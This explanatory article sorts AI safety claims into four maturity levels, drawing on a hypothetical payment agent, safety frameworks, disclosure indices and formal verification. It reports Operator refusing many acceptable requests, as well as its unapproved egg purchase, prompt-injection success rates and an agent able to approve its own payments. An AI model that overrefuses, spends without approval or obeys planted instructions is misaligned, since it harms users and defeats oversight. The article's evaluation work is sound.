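# Maturity levels for AI safety claims: defined, implemented, tested locally and externally validated

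## What the four levels mean

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system, a safeguard inside it or a practice around it keeps a named risk within a stated limit. Developers publish such claims in policies, marketing and system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), and customers and regulators act on them. Two claims with almost the same wording can rest on very different evidence. One may be backed only by a written rule, and another by software that enforces the rule, the developer's tests of that software, or a check by people with no tie to the developer. The four maturity levels (defined, implemented, tested locally and externally validated) sort claims by this evidence. They are not an official standard, and no body awards them. Some of the words also have other meanings in other fields.

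The table illustrates the four levels with a hypothetical company that sells an AI agent for ordering supplies and paying invoices. The agent must get human approval before any payment above $100. This requirement is a safeguard, which is a technical or organisational measure that aims to prevent or limit harm. Here, the harm is money leaving an account without anyone's agreement. For each level, the table gives a sentence the company could honestly publish and the evidence that would strengthen the claim.

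| Level | Sentence the evidence warrants | Evidence that would raise the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Defined | "Our specification requires the agent to obtain human approval before any payment above $100." | Code, settings or an inspection showing that the approval step exists and is active in the agent customers use |
| Implemented | "Version 2.3, as customers have run it since 1 March, contains an active approval step for payments above $100." | Results of attempts to get a payment past the step, with their number, conditions and failures |
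| Tested locally | "In 2,000 attempts on version 2.3 in our own test environment in March, no payment above $100 went through without approval." | A check by people independent of the company, on evidence they obtained or examined themselves |
| Externally validated | "In April an independent laboratory made 500 attempts of its own design on version 2.3 and got no payment above $100 past the approval step." | No higher level exists; repeat checks keep the claim current |

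Each level requires a different kind of evidence. A longer or stricter policy leaves the claim at defined, because a policy doesn't show that the software exists. A second round of tests by the company leaves it at tested locally. None of the four sentences is equivalent to "the agent cannot spend money without approval", the claim a sales page would probably make. That claim is false because the rule deliberately allows a $99 payment without approval. It also generalizes from some attempts on one version to all attempts on every version.

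Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a user's behalf, went through the first three levels in early 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* defined the behaviour by stating that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI then built this behaviour into the product and tested it. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it.

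In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen without asking, according to the columnist's account, which the NZ Herald reprinted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the total as $31.43. OpenAI told the columnist that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Anyone who had read the rule as a description of the product had more reason to feel misled than someone who had read the test result. A recall of 92% means that Operator misses about one needed confirmation in twelve, so errors like this unapproved purchase were to be expected.

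### Claims, specifications and two kinds of check

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety claim" more narrowly, for published assertions about highly capable general-purpose models that are likely to inform governance, standards or procurement, so a rule about office supplies would not qualify. Its distinction between descriptive and normative claims still applies here. Descriptive claims report a measurement, while normative claims assert that a system is safe enough or that its risks are adequately mitigated. For example, "The agent asked for approval in 92% of cases" is descriptive, and "The agent's spending is under adequate control" is normative. The measurement alone cannot support the normative claim, because someone also has to argue that 92% is enough.

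Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces validation to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match? The guide deals mostly with claims about what AI can do, but its framework can also be applied to claims about risk. For the payment agent, the claim might be that spending is adequately controlled, while the test covered only whether an approval request appears when a single payment exceeds $100. That test would support at most part of the claim.

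To check anything, an assessor needs a specification, which is a written statement of what a system or safeguard must do and under what conditions. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks against requirements, sets a low bar for what counts. It defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. Detailed requirements are much easier to check, though. Assessors will rarely disagree about whether an amount is "above $100", but they could easily disagree about what counts as "any significant action", the phrase in the Operator rule. For example, one might count putting eggs in an online basket, while another might count only paying for them.

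Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that a system meeting its specification does what people need in real use. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: am I building the product right, and am I building the right product? NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that the product can meet each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as evidence that the product achieves its purpose in its intended environment. NASA wants that evidence to come from realistic or simulated conditions and to take typical users into account.

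Suppose the payment agent orders office chairs for $1,200 and the supplier offers twelve instalments of $100. No instalment is above $100, so the agent does not request approval. It passes verification because every payment meets the specification, but the owner, who wanted a say over large purchases, learns about the chairs from a bank statement. Validation with real suppliers and payment terms might catch the problem, and so might a conversation with the owner before anyone wrote the rule.

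Operator had a milder version of the same problem. On OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, it scored 100% for avoiding unsafe output. But it scored only 55% for avoiding refusals of acceptable requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the general model it was built on. OpenAI knowingly accepted this tradeoff when it tuned refusals to be especially cautious for the first release. Still, reporting only the first score would have hidden how often Operator refused acceptable requests, which matters to users with legitimate tasks.

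The meanings of "verification" and "validation" vary across fields. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to systems engineers, apply both words to requirements as well as products, so one can validate a requirement, by checking that it represents what the customer needs, before any product exists. They also note that the US aviation regulator's engineering manual defines validation more narrowly than NASA does. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The name of the fourth level, "externally validated", also uses the word loosely. The level requires only an external check of the claim, so a laboratory that confirms the $100 threshold meets it, though the laboratory may have done only verification.

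### First, second and third parties

Who does the checking is a separate matter, for which the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines three categories. A first-party assessment is done by the person or organisation that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A test of the agent's approval step is first-party if the agent's maker runs it, second-party if a hospital runs it before giving the agent access to its accounts, and third-party if a laboratory that neither sells nor uses the agent runs it.

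Under the standard, a consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs first-party assessment, even if employed by another firm. So if an AI developer hires testers, tells them what to test and decides what to publish, its claim is at the tested-locally level, even if the results appear under the testers' name. ISO/IEC also lists regulators that enforce product law in the public interest as second parties, not third parties as many readers would expect, because they represent users, as consumer groups and purchasing agents do.

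The fourth level includes both second-party and third-party checks, as long as the people involved are free of the developer's control. The standard calls this freedom independence and distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. For example, a hospital that has already paid for the agent may be independent of the developer but still want the agent to pass. The standard calls a provider's own statement that requirements are met a declaration and reserves "certification" for a third party's statement, so a company that calls its product "certified" based on its own tests is misusing the term.

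Some tests do not fit clearly into one level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests "in collaboration with" Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attacks on AI systems. The tests concerned prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent, for example to make an unauthorised payment. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's collection, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from outside OpenAI, but whether the assessment was external in the ISO/IEC sense depends on who controlled the work, which the word "collaboration" does not establish.

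### Two meanings of "external"

Auditors call a check external when the assessor comes from outside, but medical statisticians use the word for checks on outside data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines external validation as evaluating a model on a new set of patients, usually from another place or a later time. Under that definition, the model's own developers can do the validation.

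People who build AI models mostly run the external validations themselves, at least in one well-studied area of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 486 AI models that predict heart disease and related conditions. It classed 106 of these as external validations, but in every case the investigators who had built the model also ran the validation, in the same article, so none was independent. The throat-cancer review *Clinical predictive models for recurrence and survival* labels validations "type 3" if they appeared within the development study and "type 4" if they appeared in a separate study on independent patients.

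New data are valuable even when the developer collects them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 on the development data to 0.64 on external data. The c-statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Part of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank. A more alarming example in the same article is a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. The figure fell to 0.52 after researchers matched the fracture and non-fracture cases on patient traits and on hospital details such as the make of scanner. Much of the model's performance apparently came from information about patients and hospitals.

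An outside assessor can also work without new data. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic, in the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's framework for managing severe risks), committed to giving external reviewers private versions of its risk reports. Such reviewers may catch a weak inference or an omission hidden in the public version. If they have only the report, they would find it harder to notice that a test set was unrepresentative. In the payment agent example, the auditor works this way by reading the company's March test logs without sending any payments.

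Sometimes a check is external in both senses. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* gives the example of Collins and Altman, independent researchers who tested two heart-risk scores, QRISK2 and Framingham, on new data. They found that Framingham's estimates were systematically miscalibrated and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use.

The four-level scheme follows the auditors in defining the fourth level by who did the checking. By that rule, all 106 validations in the heart-disease review count as tested locally. A developer who tries the payment agent at ten customers' offices, on invoices nobody had seen before, stays at the third level, while an auditor who spends an afternoon with old logs brings the claim to the fourth, even though the developer may well have learned more. A report of an external check therefore needs to state who did it and what data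 they used.

### Version, configuration and date

A safety claim can reach the four levels out of order, unlike an invention graded by technology readiness levels, which track its progress from idea to proven use. For example, outsiders can test a system for which nobody wrote a specification. The ISO/IEC definitions allow for this because an audit needs requirements that someone set beforehand, whereas testing only determines a characteristic of the object by some procedure. A security researcher can thus show that an agent pays a $5,000 invoice without asking anyone, even if its maker never promised otherwise. Without a specification, however, the researcher cannot show that the agent breached one. When material is secret, a claim can also meet one level without meeting another. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the Association for Computing Machinery's badges for research materials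 treat "available", "reviewed" and "validated" as distinct statuses, and reviewers may examine proprietary material that the public never sees.

Developers sometimes test versions that they never ship. To learn how often Operator made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without its safeguards on 100 typical prompts and found 13 errors. Five of these were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong recipient. The test was a sensible way to get a baseline, but its results describe a version that no customer used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company still runs many safety evaluations on models without the surrounding safeguards to see whether the underlying model behaves well on its own.

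Configuration can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks with deliberate traps, both with and without a written confirmation policy. The policy tells the model when to pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. It is the published policy most similar to the $100 rule.

| Unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's tests | Without the policy | With the policy |
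|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The older model with the policy came close to the newer model without it. A claim such as "GPT-5.6 Sol rarely makes unauthorised payments" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which column it refers to.

Even then, the result depends on the test. In July 2026, OpenAI published a score of 0.98 for GPT-5.6 Sol on confirmations before financial transactions, also with a confirmation policy in the instructions. That score does not mean that about 2% of all payments go wrong. It is compatible with the 7.4% in September because the September tasks were adversarial by design, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

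The warning matters because one product name may cover two models at once. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version running in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, so it had to distinguish the two by month of release. A test of the July version supports claims only about that version. NASA similarly advises engineers not to rely on the "pedigree" of reused hardware or software from its original application when they put it into a different system.

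A claim can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change. EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average mortality of 5.6% at the start of a study of operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, Van Calster and colleagues report, it predicted 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Patients and surgery had changed while the formula stayed the same. For this reason, they call a single external validation "only a snapshot". The same can happen with the payment agent. If a supplier adds a one-click checkout button that bypasses the approval step, an accurate test report from March may no longer describe what happens in June.

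In conformity assessment, the scope of an attestation states which objects and characteristics it covers, and surveillance repeats the checks to keep the attestation valid. Likewise, a claim's maturity level applies to a named version in a named configuration on a stated date. When the company ships version 2.4 of its agent, the laboratory's April result remains true of version 2.3, but the claim about version 2.4 is at the implemented level until somebody tests it.

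## Published policies and specifications as evidence

A claim at the defined level rests on a document, such as a safety policy, a technical specification or a signed pledge. The document shows that a named organisation made a commitment on a certain date, and whether the wording is precise enough to check later. Comparing two versions can also show what the organisation has since dropped. But the document alone doesn't show whether anyone did what it requires, since the payment company's $100 approval rule, for example, would read the same even if its engineers had never seen it.

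Most safety commitments concern work inside a company, which outsiders can't easily check. Promises to publish are an exception, because anyone can see whether the company published. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve did so, while six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, did not.

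### Making a commitment testable

Suppose the payment company publishes this sentence: "We take unauthorised spending seriously and may suspend the agent's payment function where appropriate." No later event could show that the company broke this commitment. If the agent emptied a customer's account and the company left it running, the company could answer that it had considered a suspension and found it inappropriate. A testable version might read:

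> "If the agent makes four payments above $100 without a recorded approval in any calendar month, across all customers, the head of payments will switch off its payment function for every customer within 24 hours of the fourth payment. She will publish each month's count of these payments by the tenth of the next month, starting on 10 February 2027."

The new version has a threshold (more than three payments), conditions (no recorded approval, one calendar month, all customers), an owner (the head of payments) and dates for the action and the report. An auditor with the payment log, the approval records and the time of the switch-off could probably decide in an afternoon whether she kept it. The monthly count makes the company check, since it could otherwise break the rule and never find out.

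A precise commitment can still be a bad one. This one does not limit the size of an unapproved payment, so three payments of $50,000 would be allowed. The claim also stays at the defined level, though it is now precise enough for later evidence to support or refute it.

Publishing a policy limits a company's freedom, which may help explain why vague wording is so common. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a framework without definite commitments is hard to violate.

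### Twelve frontier safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers made the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency.

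Among the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational and comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A more useful figure is 51%, which a hypothetical company would score by adopting the best provision from any of the twelve for each criterion. Since at least one company has already published each of those provisions, companies could evidently commit to much more than they do.

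There are two reasons for caution about that figure. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from companies outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors, who check a company's risk controls independently of the managers who run them. (The figure nine appears once in the study's detailed results, but they name seven companies and list scores above zero for the other five.) Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit. Amazon, one of the seven, almost certainly employs internal auditors given its size, so its score means only that its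 framework describes no role for them in managing AI risk.

Much of the weakness comes from discretionary wording. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", much like the payment company's vague sentence. OpenAI leaves all final decisions to its leadership, "including accepting residual risks". Some commitments also depend on competitors. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. An outsider would have to assess the other developer too to check whether Anthropic had applied that clause properly.

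In other commitments, the company promises to develop a safeguard but doesn't yet describe it. For example, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models that reach its highest level of concern about misalignment. The median score for measures against loss of control over AI systems was only 6%. Stelling and colleagues accept that waiting to specify safeguards may be pragmatic, since nobody yet knows which measures will work. I think a premature specification could also tie a company to the wrong safeguard. But outsiders can't judge whether the company is prepared until it describes the safeguard.

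Companies can word some commitments more firmly. Naver committed to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. Security may be easier to specify because companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity practice.

Companies also change their wording. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" for the comparison, so someone must now decide which period to use. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version has only "may notify". The written commitments became weaker, though the companies' practice may not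 have changed. Anthropic's version 3, released in February 2026, too late for the scoring, dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic published its reasons at length, so readers could challenge them.

### What the scores leave unmeasured

A framework score will be too low for a careful company that publishes little and too high for a company that ignores its own detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

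Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also report that Grok 4's results on cyberattack evaluations exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. They do not include a reply from xAI. The company could perhaps have argued that a draft does not bind it, and the dispute would then be about which document was in force. The missing model card was easy to spot because xAI had promised to publish evaluation results. If xAI had skipped an internal test instead, outsiders would probably not have known.

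The scores also don't measure whether the promised processes are any good. A company can earn credit for setting a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find problems. Companies earn points for detail, too. Amazon's three pages on security got 74%, the highest score for such measures, while xAI got 0% for stating only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Taken literally, xAI made the stronger claim, because it said the standards were already in place, but it named no measure that anyone could look for.

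Assessments that consider more than framework wording rank the companies differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on wording, 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence such as published safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither ranking establishes which company is safer.

### "Not disclosed" and "not done"

Two other projects examined what companies disclose about their work, including the tests they have run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. Developers could earn one point on each of 100 indicators by disclosing a specific piece of information. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two team members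 scored each indicator independently, and companies could then contest the results.

The average score was 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average had been 58 in 2024. But only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter, so the fall doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. The results on risks and safeguards are more relevant here:

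| What the developer disclosed about its main model | Developers (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Safeguards it added after the initial training | 8 |
| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of pre-release risk evaluations, published at release | 4 |
| Evaluations of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those safeguard evaluations | 0 |

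Eight developers describe their safeguards, but only three of them (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish evidence of how well the safeguards work. The table therefore has no test results for the other five. Naming an outside evaluator isn't enough to show external validation.

Public evidence is even scarcer for agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. They relied on public information and corrections from developers, and ran no tests themselves. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. For 23, they found no information about third-party testing, and they count only three with documented third-party tests: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The other four fall into neither group. Some disclosures contain little detail. HubSpot, for instance,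 names the firm that tried to break into its agent product but gives no methods or results.

Staufer and colleagues looked for tests of the agents themselves. Many of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which those companies may have tested separately. Such tests are useful, but they don't cover the tools, memory and approval steps that another company has built around the model.

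In the agent index, "None found" means that the researchers found nothing public, while "None" means they confirmed that nothing exists. It would therefore be wrong to report that 25 of 30 agents "have had no safety testing".

An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were keeping a promise to protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues later found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, and some may have added protections since the earlier study, but at least part of the earlier gap was probably a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of protections.

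Developers get credit on the transparency indicator for pre-release risk evaluations only if they publish them at release. A company that publishes a month late therefore gets the same zero as one that ran no evaluation. Google isn't among the four developers credited, but Staufer and colleagues list it among the companies that publish system cards covering catastrophic risks.

A lack of published safety tests is still weak evidence of a problem with an agent, so a reader can reasonably be a little less confident in it. Twelve of the 13 developers publish capability results, which help sell their products, but only four publish risk results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits. If so, a company whose tests went badly has more reason to withhold the results than one whose tests went well. However, "no published test" is a more accurate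 description than "untested", because the reader doesn't know whether the agent was tested.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
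- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement

Much of the accord's wording is vague. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies' controls should be "robust" and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what the auditors must test.

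The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies and the White House agreed on some. The first two columns below follow the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third gives the evidence an outsider would need.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that a company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's members and mandate, if the company reveals them |
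| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, with records of staff applying them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Minutes would show a meeting, but a company without one could still say it had aimed for one |

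The weak wording in the last row comes from a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, which Reuters quotes in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The commitments now have owners and dates, but still no thresholds. A company could keep the auditor promise by signing a contract on 31 December, because the companies set no date for finishing an audit. The minimum standards for auditing the controls are also due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Until then, the auditor would have to use whatever standards the company already had or help write new ones, and helping to write them would make its later audit less independent.

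After the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that the labs' technology will work as intended. As of 6 December, no deadline had passed, and none of the six companies appeared to have named its auditor. If they all name one by 31 December, they will have kept a promise about hiring auditors, but it will remain unclear whether their safety controls work until an auditor examines them and reports its findings.

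## Proofs, inspections and incident reports: whether a safeguard was built as specified

A claim moves from defined to implemented when someone shows that the safeguard exists and matches its specification. A mathematical proof about the code can show this, and so can an inspection of the system and its records. Incidents also provide evidence when they reveal that a safeguard people relied on was missing.

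### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A test shows what a program did on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification, the practice of proving properties of software mathematically, covers every input of a stated kind at once, much as a proof in algebra covers every number. For the payment agent, an engineer would start by turning the approval rule into a precise statement about the program:

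> For every payment above $100 that the program sends, the approval database already holds a matching approval record at the moment of sending.

She also needs a model of the machine, a mathematical description of what each instruction in the program does. She or an AI system derives the statement step by step from the program and this model. A proof checker, such as Rocq or Lean, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones and rejects the proof if any step does not. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, so a proof by an AI system is worth as much as one by a person.

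Someone still has to read the theorem's statement carefully. The theorem is about records in a database, so an agent that can write to that database could approve its own payments without making the theorem false. The theorem would also hold for the $1,200 of office chairs, because no instalment was above $100.

The trusted computing base is everything that a proof takes for granted. It usually includes the proof checker, the model of the machine and any software the program needs to run. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify the kernel, or core, of xv6, a small operating system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof, which also covers software running on top of the kernel, has about 1.6 million. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the model of the RISC-V processor,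 which is part of the trusted computing base. The researchers claim only to have proved their exact theorem and reject "xv6 is correct or bug-free" as too vague.

Other projects publish similar warnings. When the Ethereum Foundation announced proofs about a system called SP1, it listed what readers still have to trust, including the tools that translate the code into the proof language, any later processing of that code, and the theorem statements themselves. The maintainers of seL4, an operating system kernel with one of the best-known proofs in the field, caution that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture.

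### The 123 libraries

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. According to Anthropic, the original verification of seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026, the company announced a much cheaper approach. It and Theorem, a program-verification firm, had used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared code on which other programs are built.

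RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes how Claude turned libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library, would not lead to a crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it could patch the code and write a new proof for the patched version.

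Ordinary testing had missed some of these bugs for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that a fuzz test would be unlikely to reach. A proof applies to large inputs as well as small ones, up to the size it covers.

The results have several limits:

- The proofs cover programs for RISC-V processors, while most phones and servers use other kinds. Since the proofs concern compiled machine code, the same library compiled for another processor would need a new proof.
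- The programs are single-threaded, meaning that they do one thing at a time, and they run in a mathematical model of Linux. Bugs that arise when two tasks interfere with each other are out of scope.
- Each guarantee applies only to the properties, inputs and assumptions written into that proof. For crashes from memory errors, Anthropic's announcement gives the guarantee as covering any input up to a set size.

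A program can also be wrong without crashing. An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could still be proven never to crash. A specification derived from a fuzz test will tend to have this limit because fuzz tests mostly check for crashes.

The project is also an unusual case for the four-level scheme because Anthropic's proofs are an outside check of libraries it didn't develop. Anyone with a copy of a proof can easily check it again by running Rocq. A person who understands the library still has to decide whether the theorem is the one users need.

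### Where verified systems failed anyway

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that already had machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems like these keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service can continue when one fails. The researchers read the code, tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and spent more than eight months searching for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

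| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code between the verified program and the network or disk) | 11 | A server discarded its old saved data before safely writing the new copy, so a crash between the two steps lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the tools could let an incorrect program pass |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
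| Verified protocols | 0 | None found |

The proofs apparently worked for the parts of the systems they covered. Distributed protocols are hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues note that even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The bugs were in the surrounding components, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The proofs relied on false assumptions about these components. For example, Chapar's verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the code around it sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

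The most instructive bug was an omission in IronFleet's specification, and it did no damage. The software could recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, which in a payment system would prevent an invoice from being paid twice, but the specification didn't require this feature. When the researchers disabled it by changing seven lines of code, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and hadn't understood the guarantee they had proved to include the feature. They then added a comment to the code to make this clear.

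Developers can check a specification by deliberately breaking the program, for instance by deleting a statement, and seeing whether verification fails. If verification still succeeds, either the deleted statement was unnecessary or the specification is missing something. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically, as part of a larger test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

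Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code, so they may have undercounted bugs elsewhere. But a test from April 2026, described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), found a similar pattern. It targeted lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and then set the agent to attack it.

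In about 106 million test executions, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a flaw in the unverified code that reads archive files, and another in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which compiled Lean programs depend. The second flaw is more worrying because it also affects programs unrelated to lean-zip. The round-trip theorem wouldn't have helped with either flaw, because it concerns data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send a file made some other way.

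### Who writes the specification, and what customers run

A proof checker can catch a bad proof, but not a valid proof of the wrong thing. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about AI companies that verify software, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. One sensible response is to let AI systems write the proofs and keep people in charge of the specifications. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, did this for parts of another compression library. Agents constructed proofs for one of the library's functions over 1,595 sessions, while people decided the specifications.

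Readers can also take a proof to cover more than it does. In November 2026, a Google DeepMind team proved that a compiled library containing the encryption code of Signal, a private messaging app, matches its specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the result as "meaning Signal is safe". The proof runs to millions of lines of Lean, but it covers only the encryption library as compiled for one family of processors. It doesn't cover the rest of the app or rule out a thief reading messages on an unlocked phone.

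When an AI model runs on a company's servers, customers normally can't tell whether they are using the model that somebody verified. The company could send their requests to a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator can't confirm that customers get the model it tested. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, addresses this problem with a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular reply.

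Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proof had an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor compared with running the same model normally, so a company would probably use FlashProve for spot checks and not for every reply. FlashProve also has the gap between specification and code that it is meant to help close elsewhere, since the team doesn't promise that its paper, its protocol in Lean and its running code all match.

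For the payment agent, FlashProve could confirm that the tested model wrote a given reply. It wouldn't confirm that the approval step was active, because that step is separate software.

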